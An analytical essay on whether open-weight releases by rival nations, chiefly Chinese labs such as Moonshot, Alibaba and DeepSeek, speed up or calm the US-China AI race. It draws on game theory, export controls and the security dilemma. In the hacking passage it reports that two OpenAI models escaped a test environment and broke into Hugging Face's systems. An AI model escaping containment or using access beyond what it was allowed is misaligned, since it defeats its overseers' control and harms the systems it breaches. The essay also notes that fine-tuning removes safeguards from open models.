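# Whether open-weight releases by competing nations intensify or dampen the AI race

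## What an open-weight release is and what counts as a race

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. In 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, while the leading American companies sell access to their best models and keep the weights on their own servers. Many people in government and industry see the two countries as rivals in a race, but they disagree about how it changes when one side releases a strong model. The other side may slow down because it can see what its rival has, or speed up because the release helps everyone behind it catch up.

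### What a download contains

During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well. These numbers, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to dials, store most of what the model has learned. A developer that keeps them private can still offer hosted access, which lets outsiders use the model through an app or an API (an interface over which other companies' programs send requests). A model is closed if outsiders can reach it only through services that its developer runs or licenses.

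The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, lists seven levels of access to a model. The first four, usually called closed, are no access outside the developer, access through a chat app, API access, and API access with the option of some further training. The last three, called open-weight, are downloadable weights, weights with training data and code under some restrictions, and weights, data and code with no restrictions.

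Politicians and companies often call open-weight releases "open source," which overstates what developers share. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, reserves that term for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classes the big Chinese model families as open weights only.

An open-weight release can include more than the weights. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the four Chinese model families they profiled each came with weights, architecture, code and a technical report. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it also released key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Developers usually keep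 the training data private, along with much of the information about how they chose and mixed it and what they tried and dropped. A downloader can therefore use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

The download also doesn't include the hardware needed to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can handle. Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3. Publishing the weights allowed companies with more chips to host the model instead.

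An open-weight release covers only the version released. Moonshot opened an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were out by 5 November. But people who had downloaded K3 had no claim on its successor, and Moonshot could have kept the new weights private.

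A licence sets the terms of use. DeepSeek uses the standard MIT License, which permits nearly anything. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of the custom terms.

### Changing a model, copying it and taking it back

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a new language, specialty or style. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a published one. Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, for instance, is a model from the Chinese company Alibaba adapted to the languages of Southeast Asia.

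Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Answers from an API are enough, so closed models can be distilled too, but open weights make it easier. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that virtually all the major American laboratories have complained of Chinese distillation of their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones built on Alibaba's Qwen and on Llama, from the American company Meta. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) points out that the American chipmaker Nvidia has in turn long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in training its own Nemotron family.

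A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete the file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept or reposted a copy still has the model. The host of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas the publisher of weights can only offer a new file and hope that people switch. It also cannot monitor how people use the old one. With enough fine-tuning, a user can remove any model's safeguards, and people have made thousands of open-weight models this way, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites findings that even fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken safeguards.

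The precautions therefore have to come before publication. One is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training, though it may also weaken some of the model's useful skills.

### The companies in December 2026

Four Chinese developers matter most to the argument. Alibaba, the country's leading cloud provider, publishes the Qwen family. In August 2026 it launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted service and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous with R1 in January 2025 and released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly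 Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. It is on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

In the United States, Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service. OpenAI and Google do the same with their most capable models, but each also publishes the weights of another model family (gpt-oss and Gemma, respectively). Meta popularised open weights with Llama in 2023 and later turned towards closed models. It partly reversed course on 15 October 2026 by releasing Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that received extra safety training before release (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Nvidia publishes Nemotron with most of its training data and expects to release the first Nemotron 4 model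 in early 2027.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. The developer ahead is the leader, those behind it are laggards, and the distance between them, in months or in capability, is the lead. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time an open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier. One month's scores on one index are weak evidence of a lasting position. The more common measure is the release lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs comparably. Early in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year.

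### Four things to measure

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster, take more risk or hide more because others might get ahead. Nobody can observe that pressure directly. People who say a race is "heating up" may mean different signs of it, so it helps to distinguish four of them.

The race is most visible in how quickly better models appear and how much money goes into chips, data centres and training. Measuring even these takes care. DeepSeek (2026) lists seven model releases for 2025 and five for 2026 up to mid-November, but it counts a small update the same as a new generation, so the total is a poor measure of the company's pace.

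Safety effort given up means the testing, security work or delay that a developer would have chosen if it had felt less hurried. This is harder to see. An outsider can sometimes count the weeks between a finished model and its release, but can't observe how long the developer would otherwise have waited.

Secrecy means that developers hide weights, methods, test results or the existence of a model from one another and from governments. A company can be more secretive about some models than others.

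Another measure of a race is the number of contenders near the frontier, which depends on how "near" is defined. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 48.6 in the September listing on Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. If the scale held steady into October, Z.ai counted as a contender under a ten-point cut-off but not a five-point one, while Moonshot counted under both. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large Chinese companies from other parts of the tech industry that have begun building language models from scratch, but newcomers count only once they get close to the frontier.

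A single release can push these measures in opposite directions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights and said it had reduced the model's hacking skills. This added safety effort, and the release also reduced secrecy, since outsiders can now examine the model themselves. But any company can also build on a system that scored three points below the top of the index, which makes it easier for new contenders to get near the frontier. K3.1 Pro also came only three months after K3, which doesn't suggest that development is slowing.

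### The same model, open or closed

A rival's open release shows competitors that the rival can build such a model and that it has given the model away. The first fact would alarm a competitor even if the rival had kept the weights private. To separate the effects of the two, let *M* stand for any of the four measures and compare three situations: the rival publishes the weights, it offers the same model only as a hosted service, or it has no such model.

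*M*(open) − *M*(none) = [*M*(open) − *M*(closed)] + [*M*(closed) − *M*(none)]

The first bracket is the effect of the rival's openness, and the second is the effect of its capability. Only the first bears on whether open releases intensify a race. Comparing the weeks before a release with the weeks after it estimates the left-hand side, which combines both effects, and it is easy to attribute the whole estimate to openness by mistake.

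Much of the reaction to Kimi K3 could easily lead to this mistake. Chan argues that K3 surprised Washington because the gap between the two countries was smaller than people had thought. A closed K3 with the same abilities would have shown the same gap.

Release schedules offer a partial way to separate reactions to a model from reactions to the release of its weights. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and published the weights on 27 July, so reactions during those ten days were to a model that was still closed. Alibaba planned a similar interval for Qwen3.8-Max. This test is rough because both companies had announced in advance that they would release the weights, and rivals could respond to that promise.

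How informative an open-weight release looks also depends on whether it is compared with a hosted model or with one its developer keeps entirely private. Outsiders can query a hosted model and score its answers, but they can learn almost nothing about a private one, so openness looks much more informative when the alternative is private. Hosted access is the fairer comparison for companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which sell access to their models anyway.

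The two effects are also hard to separate over a series of releases. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese laboratories started by building on Meta's Llama, so part of the Chinese capability that now worries US officials grew out of earlier American openness. The equation holds for one release at a time. Under a policy of repeated releases, "the same model kept closed" may be a model that nobody could have built without the earlier releases.

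### Two opposing theses

Those who think open releases dampen the race argue that countries can go more slowly when they have less to fear from rivals and less to gain from leading. A government that cannot see its rival's best model has to plan for the worst, which means building faster. If the weights are published, any laboratory or agency can run the model on its own machines, measure its capabilities and study its internals without asking the developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, describes Chinese open models as important research samples for institutions overseas, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Free models also make a lead less profitable. If a company a few months behind gives away most of what the leader sells,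 investors have less reason to fund the next round of rapid development. Countries that can run a good model at home need not launch a crash programme of their own, or fear the oligopoly of a few companies and nations that Xinhua blames on closed development.

The argument that open releases intensify the race starts with the leader's lead over its rivals. The leader can use part of that lead for testing, security and delay without being overtaken, and that part is its safety margin. A published model shrinks the margin by giving every laggard, at home and abroad, a starting point that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and nobody can restore the margin by recalling the weights. It also brings more developers close to the frontier, and so more who might refuse to wait. Free models reduce the revenue that leaders need to repay their data centres. Leaders can then charge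 only for capabilities that nobody has published yet, so they have to reach them sooner. Seeing a rival's last model offers little reassurance, because the rival may be holding back a better one. Governments also begin to compete over whose models the world builds on. NVIDIA already presents its new open models as a way to advance American technology leadership, and a country that sees adoption in those terms will answer each foreign release with a stronger one of its own.

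## Why the side that is behind gives its models away

A developer that publishes its weights gives up some sales and hands competitors a model they did not pay to train. One explanation for why developers do it is that openness suits those that are behind. If developers publish only while it suits them, any effect their releases have on the race will last only that long.

### A race in which players open or close

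Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, turned this explanation into a game. The players, which can be companies or countries, each have a position in the race, measured in scientific progress. Each decides whether to publish its model. Publishing moves a player forward because outsiders fix bugs and suggest improvements, and because a good reputation attracts recruits. It also moves rivals forward, since they can study the model and build on it. The final position of player i is

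μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

Here dᵢ is player i's position if nobody publishes anything, and aᵢ is 1 if player i publishes its model and 0 if it doesn't. Player i gains δᵢ from publishing its own model and Δⱼᵢ from player j's release, and the sum runs over all the other players.

The winner takes everything, so players care only about how they stand against their best rival:

uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest μ among the other players)

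Publishing therefore pays if the player's own gain, δᵢ, is larger than the resulting rise in the position of its best rival.

Suppose a laggard stands at 80 and a leader at 100. If the laggard publishes, it gains 5 and the leader gains 2. If the leader publishes, it also gains 5, but the laggard gains 8 because it has more to learn.

| Who publishes | Laggard | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 100 | 20 |
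| Laggard only | 85 | 102 | 17 |
| Leader only | 88 | 105 | 17 |
| Both | 93 | 107 | 14 |

The laggard wants a small gap, so it does better by publishing its weights regardless of what the leader does, while the leader wants a large gap and does better by staying closed. The game settles with the laggard open and the leader closed, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. This resembles the situation in 2026, with strong Chinese models open and the best American ones closed. It also fits Meta, which trails its American rivals and has gone back to publishing weights.

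When the game has only two players, the side that is behind voluntarily releases a model only if doing so narrows the leader's lead.

The starting positions of 80 and 100 do not directly affect these decisions. The laggard publishes because 5 is more than 2, and the leader holds back because 5 is less than 8. So the result depends on the assumption that a leader learns little from a weaker developer's model. Mladenovic and colleagues consider this reasonable for players that are well behind. The assumption is less safe when players are close, and American companies do learn from Chinese releases, as Nvidia's reliance on DeepSeek's models shows.

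A developer's position matters more directly when there are three players. If the laggard's release lifts a third developer from 70 to 82, the laggard loses nothing in the game, because its best rival is still the leader at 102. A laggard can therefore ignore the help it gives to everyone except the leader. Real companies may worry more about helping other rivals. Moonshot, for example, competes with DeepSeek for Chinese engineers and investors regardless of who is ahead in California.

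In another version of the game, players can publish part of what they have, such as the weights without the training data. Suppose that a leader at 100 would gain 5 from publishing everything, while a rival at 80 would gain nothing and a rival at 70 would gain 20. Full release would put the leader at 105 and the weaker rival at 90, cutting the lead from 20 to 15. If the leader published half, and the effects halved too, the leader would be at 102.5 and both rivals at 80, so the lead would grow to 22.5. A calculation like this could explain why OpenAI and Google publish a second family of models while keeping their best ones closed.

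The game leaves out most of what people fear about a race, including accidents and skipped safety work. Mladenovic and colleagues define the social good as total scientific progress, so everyone moving faster counts as a better outcome. The game also leaves out money and any government that could forbid a release or pay for one.

The game also leaves out two ways a release could dampen or intensify the race. The players already know one another's positions, so a release cannot reassure anyone by revealing what a rival has. Each player's internal progress is fixed in advance, so a release cannot frighten anyone into speeding up. The game can therefore help explain who publishes, but not whether publishing makes the race worse.

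### When openness pays

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate the return on openness from model documentation and data on Hugging Face. In their economic model, companies first choose how open to make each AI model. Application developers then choose which one to build on, weighing quality, openness and the cost of use. Open models are easier to adapt, but developers who run a model themselves have to maintain it.

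A company that opens its model loses some API revenue and may strengthen its rivals. In return, more developers build on the model, and the company can learn from their applications and fine-tuning. Unlike Linux volunteers, who improve the program itself, these developers mostly leave the published weights as they are, and the company benefits when it trains its next generation of models. A better model then attracts more developers, and the cycle repeats.

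Jamison and Yu found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term costs. A company would have to recover the rest later, through better models and wider adoption.

Jamison and Yu inferred those later benefits rather than observing them. They set the costs of openness so that their model matched how open companies had been, assumed that the companies had chosen well, and calculated how much the future had to be worth to justify the choice. If a company published to please officials or impress recruits, this method could lead them to mistake that motive for an expectation of better models. The data also cover a short period, and the researchers call their estimates preliminary. The estimates suggest that companies publish for something beyond immediate revenue, but are weaker evidence of what it is.

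If openness is an investment, a company needs enough money to wait for the return, or something else to sell in the meantime. Jamison and Yu cite a theoretical study by Leisten (2025) in which giving a model away is profitable if the company earns enough from related services such as hosting. Alibaba is well placed to do this because it has a large cloud business, but a startup with few chips is not. In late 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues judged it uncertain whether the Chinese developers' business strategies would be viable in the long term.

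### Why openness suits China

American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the best AI chips. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a startup with too few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, as they did with Kimi K3.

The Chinese government has its own interest in this arrangement. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official support for open weights as a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese founders estimate that this shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Chinese chipmakers can also design their products around open models, and the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights that are already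 public.

The chip shortage may be becoming a weaker motive for Chinese laboratories to release their models. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis." He reports that the laboratories still want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around the shortage. One drawback is that engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips.

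Publishing also helps young companies get noticed. Webster argues that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese startups how an open release could attract investors and staff. Baidu, an established company that had kept its models closed, has since published the weights of some of its flagship models.

Releasing open weights can also win influence abroad, especially in the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An essay in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telecom markets. A country can get the weights almost free, but it needs much other technology to use them and may come to depend on whoever supplies it. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen might buy more from Chinese cloud providers.

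China's commerce ministry also links AI technology exports to diplomacy. In October 2026 it promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and for companies that help set international standards. Widespread use of Chinese models could help China shape those standards, since engineers tend to favour standards that suit the tools they already have.

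According to Meinhardt and colleagues, official support has played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open models, but it is not the only cause and might not continue. Companies also change their minds about open releases without pressure from the state. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, since Alibaba can serve customers on its own infrastructure and wants to sell them other services. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing its top models, and this time asked other hosting companies for a share of their revenue. Alibaba was behind the American leaders both times, so its position in the race cannot explain the reversal.

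### Whether Beijing will keep allowing it

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options went as far as a ban on public release. The restrictions might have covered both open and closed models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also considered making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence and limiting funding for AI startups.

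Hacking was one of the main worries. In June the US government had briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models because of the models' hacking abilities, and FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the Chinese discussions as mirroring that step. It is less clear how dangerous the Chinese models were. RANE rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments that put the top Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones in offensive hacking. The analysis also found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting such operations.

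Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," but also to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability." Some observers took the first phrase as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster notes that the words "open source and openness" go back to a 2017 government plan, which predates the current kind of model. He concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In August Cheung and Wang saw a compromise taking shape in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

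China's government published draft rules on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would ban companies from exporting AI systems that write and alter malicious software, or models trained on what China classes as core data. Companies would need a licence to export the other listed technologies. The criteria for listing include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, having more than two trillion parameters and ranking among the world's ten most capable models, according to Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold.

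The controls would treat open releases leniently. The ministry's spokesperson said in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that they would not cover technology already in the public domain. Companies that wanted to open-source restricted technology would automatically receive a licence almost as soon as they applied. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without an export licence. Hosted access would therefore be slightly less restricted than open release, presumably because the company keeps the weights.

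CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats China's draft export-control list as a possible turn away from openness. Chinese experts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, call it a routine update that will not impede international exchange. Early practice favours the milder reading. From 16 October until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the ministry before exporting the listed technologies. Wallstreetcn reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

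Even so, the draft would require official approval for the largest open releases, and officials could later make that approval discretionary instead of automatic. Because of the top-ten criterion, the controls would also cover more Chinese models as more of them reach the frontier.

### What happens if the gap closes

As the laggard catches up, its models get stronger and the leader learns more from them. Suppose the laggard now stands at 97 against the leader's 100. Releasing its model still adds 5 to its own position, but it adds 6 to the leader's, which would widen the gap from 3 to 4. The laggard therefore stops publishing while it is still behind, because the leader would learn too much.

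Jamison and Yu cite an empirical study by Habibi (2025), which found that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model's quality approaches the frontier. The Chinese government may also become less tolerant of open releases. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American developers to run into unexpected dangers first, which could give Chinese officials time to block a risky release. Officials would lose that warning if Chinese models caught up. And if Chinese companies obtained enough chips to serve their own customers, they would have less need for others to host their models.

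Recent releases are evidence that Chinese developers will not stop publishing their models soon. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within three points of the top model on one index, and Moonshot still published it. Some reasons for openness would also remain if China took the lead, since a leading country can still want foreign engineers to build on its models and foreign governments to adopt its standards. Chinese developers would not all catch up at the same time, either. If Moonshot reached the frontier and stopped publishing, DeepSeek or Z.ai might still gain from openness, though the best open-weight models would then trail the best closed ones in both countries. A government ban would be a more serious threat to openness, since it could stop every Chinese developer at once.

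This makes openness an unreliable way to calm the race. If American officials feel safer because they can examine the best Chinese models, they could lose that reassurance just as those models caught up with their own. Officials who expect this have less reason to relax now, and they might take a sudden end to publication as a sign that China had something to hide. Laggards would also stop getting new models to help them catch up, which would remove one source of pressure on the leader. But laggards everywhere could keep building on the models already published for as long as those remained competitive, while outsiders could no longer inspect the new ones.

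## The security dilemma: whether an open rival is less frightening

Two states can arm against each other even when neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No authority above states enforces agreements, so each state must protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Britain, for example, once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid a rival's coast and cut off its colonies, so other countries had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. If they built more ships in response, Britain became less safe too.

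Publishing an AI model might ease this kind of fear, because a rival can then examine the model instead of guessing about it. The effect depends on what states are afraid of.

In Jervis's account, states most fear holding back while the other side arms. A state that could survive this can wait to see what its rival does, but one that couldn't has to react to the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, whereas supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. There is a similar disagreement in AI policy, where people who expect the first country with very powerful AI to dominate all the others see little room for waiting.

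States also underestimate how alarming they look. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only an aggressor had reason to fear the NATO treaty. A government that reasons like this will take a frightened rival's objections as proof of hostility.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

The severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a state adds 100 units of arms, and each side then responds to the other's latest increase with one *r* times as large. If defending is easier and *r* is 0.5, the increases are 100, 50, 25 and so on, and never total more than 200. If attacking is easier and *r* is 1.2, the increases are 100, 120, 144 and so on, and keep growing. When attacking is easier, both sides also have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

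The other condition is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fixed fort cannot be used to invade, while heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army that plans to break through forts. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another and are warned when a rival starts acquiring offensive weapons. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

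| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises can turn into wars | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get a warning | Doubly stable |

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. General-purpose AI models tend to have low distinguishability because they are easy to convert from civilian to military use. An army could adapt a diagnostic model for battlefield triage, or a customer-support model for intelligence analysis.

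Attack and defence are just as hard to tell apart in hacking, since anyone who finds a software flaw can either fix it or exploit it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). That autumn, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public accounts cited in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee.

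AI therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table. The column is harder to settle because it depends on whether defenders can repair their systems faster than attackers can find ways in. Openness changes who can use a model and how much rivals know about it, but not what the model can be used for. A closed GLM-5.2 would have had the same mixture of uses.

### The argument for reassurance

The case for thinking that an open rival is less frightening has four premises:

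1. Rivals speed up partly because they cannot see each other's progress and plan for the worst.
2. Published weights show what a rival's model can really do.
3. Knowing this lowers the worst-case guess.
4. A government or company that has lowered its guess races less.

Governments worry about AI they cannot examine. In September 2026, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, though he did not accuse anyone of using either model to attack the country (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that governments may fear a decisive American advantage in AI even if no such advantage is technically possible. Those governments might respond with a preventive attack, or develop their own AI recklessly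 to keep up.

But secrecy is only part of the problem. Chen objected to what the American models can do, and publishing their weights would have made those abilities available to many more people. Companies also race for customers and investors, and would still do so even if they could inspect every rival's model.

The second premise is better supported. Hosted access already lets outsiders measure a good deal, and weights let them measure more, though much remains hidden. A government that has the weights can test the model in secret, without sending its questions to a foreign company's servers. It can also fine-tune the model to see what it does without safeguards, and be sure that the developer has not changed the model partway through testing.

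| Subject | What outsiders can learn from the weights | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on any test they choose to run | Whether the developer has a stronger model |
| Design | The model's size and architecture | The training data and the experiments that failed |
| Behaviour | What the model refuses to do, and how easily fine-tuning removes the refusals | Behaviour that their tests do not trigger |
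| Military value | How well the published version handles military tasks | Versions that armed forces have adapted with secret data |
| Pace | How much the model improved on the previous release | The next training run |

Some of these gaps matter little for reassurance. A government can judge how well a model writes malicious software without knowing what the developer trained it on. Gaps in what it knows about unreleased models, military versions and the next training run matter much more, because worst-case planners worry about those.

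### Why better knowledge can raise the guess

The argument is weakest where it assumes that knowing more about a rival's AI will lower estimates of its capability. A developer cannot release a better model than it can build, so a release proves that it has reached at least that model's level. A worst-case planner wants to know the most capable model the developer could have, which the release does not show.

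Let *p* be the ability of the published model and *h* the largest extra ability that observers think the developer could be hiding. After the release, their worst-case guess is *p* + *h*. If their guess beforehand was *W*, the release reassures them only if

*p* + *h* < *W*

Suppose American officials fear that a Chinese laboratory has reached 90 on some scale of ability, and believe that its best model could be up to 10 points better than the one it publishes. If it publishes a model that scores 75, their worst case falls from 90 to 85. If the published model scores 85, their worst case rises to 95. The officials are better informed in both cases, but only the weaker model reassures them.

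Tests of Chinese models have been both reassuring and alarming. The American and British analysis that put the top Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking was reassuring for anyone who had believed the two countries were level. But the House report describes more alarming tests of a newer Zhipu (Z.ai) model. In September 2026 an American developer found that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committee chairmen concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity.

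How much a developer could be hiding depends partly on its release habits. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of opening it to paying users, which suggests that it does not hold finished models back for long. The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma reveal less about what their developers have built, since both companies sell stronger models and may have even better ones unreleased. Government rules can also widen the gap between what developers have and what they release. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought China might soon tighten its rules as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. If Beijing held back only the strongest models, foreign observers would still get regular releases but would learn less from them about what China had.

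Jervis's discussion of inspection suggests a more modest role for openness. Inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of danger, which makes cooperation easier for now, but even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful. Open releases do some of this, because outsiders can follow a developer's progress from one model to the next and would notice if it suddenly stopped publishing. But unlike an arms inspector, who can see a weapon under construction, they see the weights only after training has finished.

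### Whether a lower guess slows anyone down

Inspection helps when each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. A government that wants to lead in AI regardless of what its rival does has no reason to slow down when it learns that the rival is weaker than expected.

Governments can also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Between the world wars, Britain and France both faced Germany. France saw more of a threat and, in the early years, was willing to give up more for security, so it kept a larger army and reacted faster. American and Chinese officials likewise judge each other's models through their own expectations, which test scores may not change.

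Knowing more about a rival's progress might even be dangerous. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty about AI can favour cooperation, because nobody can be confident of winning. If it became clear who would win, the losing side might see a threat to its existence and take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. In some formal models of races, information can also add to the risk. This objection applies most to a release that reveals a large gap between the two sides, because one that shows them to be close leaves the outcome in doubt.

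A release can also reassure a rival by making it less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American defence analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since it would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack. A country that downloads a strong model gains some protection too, because nobody can cut it off from that level of AI. But Jervis adds the condition that such help must not make the other side more able to threaten the state that gives it. A model that is good at hacking may well violate that condition.

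### Whether a release counts as a signal of good intentions

Weights are evidence of what a rival can do, but not of what it wants. To show peaceful intentions, a state can send a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would find too expensive to fake. Let *c* be the cost of the act. Let *G*(peaceful) and *G*(hostile) be what each kind of state would gain if its rival believed the signal. The act separates the two if

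*G*(hostile) < *c* < *G*(peaceful)

Only a peaceful state then finds the signal worth sending. The cost may also differ between peaceful and hostile states. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe a disagreement among scholars about how often such signals are available. Offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even peaceful ones end up competing. Their opponents think a peaceful state should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to be believable but isn't too risky to send.

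Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when it mobilises troops, or tie its hands, for example with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added instalment costs, which the state incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs up front but can partly recover through its later conduct. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

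An open-weight release most resembles a sunk cost, since the developer cannot take the model back. But a laggard may gain from publishing, as it did in the previous section's game by narrowing the gap. A hostile laggard would publish for the same reason as a peaceful one, so the release is no evidence of good intentions. A leader that publishes gives up part of its lead, so the release of a top American model would be a more convincing signal than the release of a Chinese model that is still catching up. Yet the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

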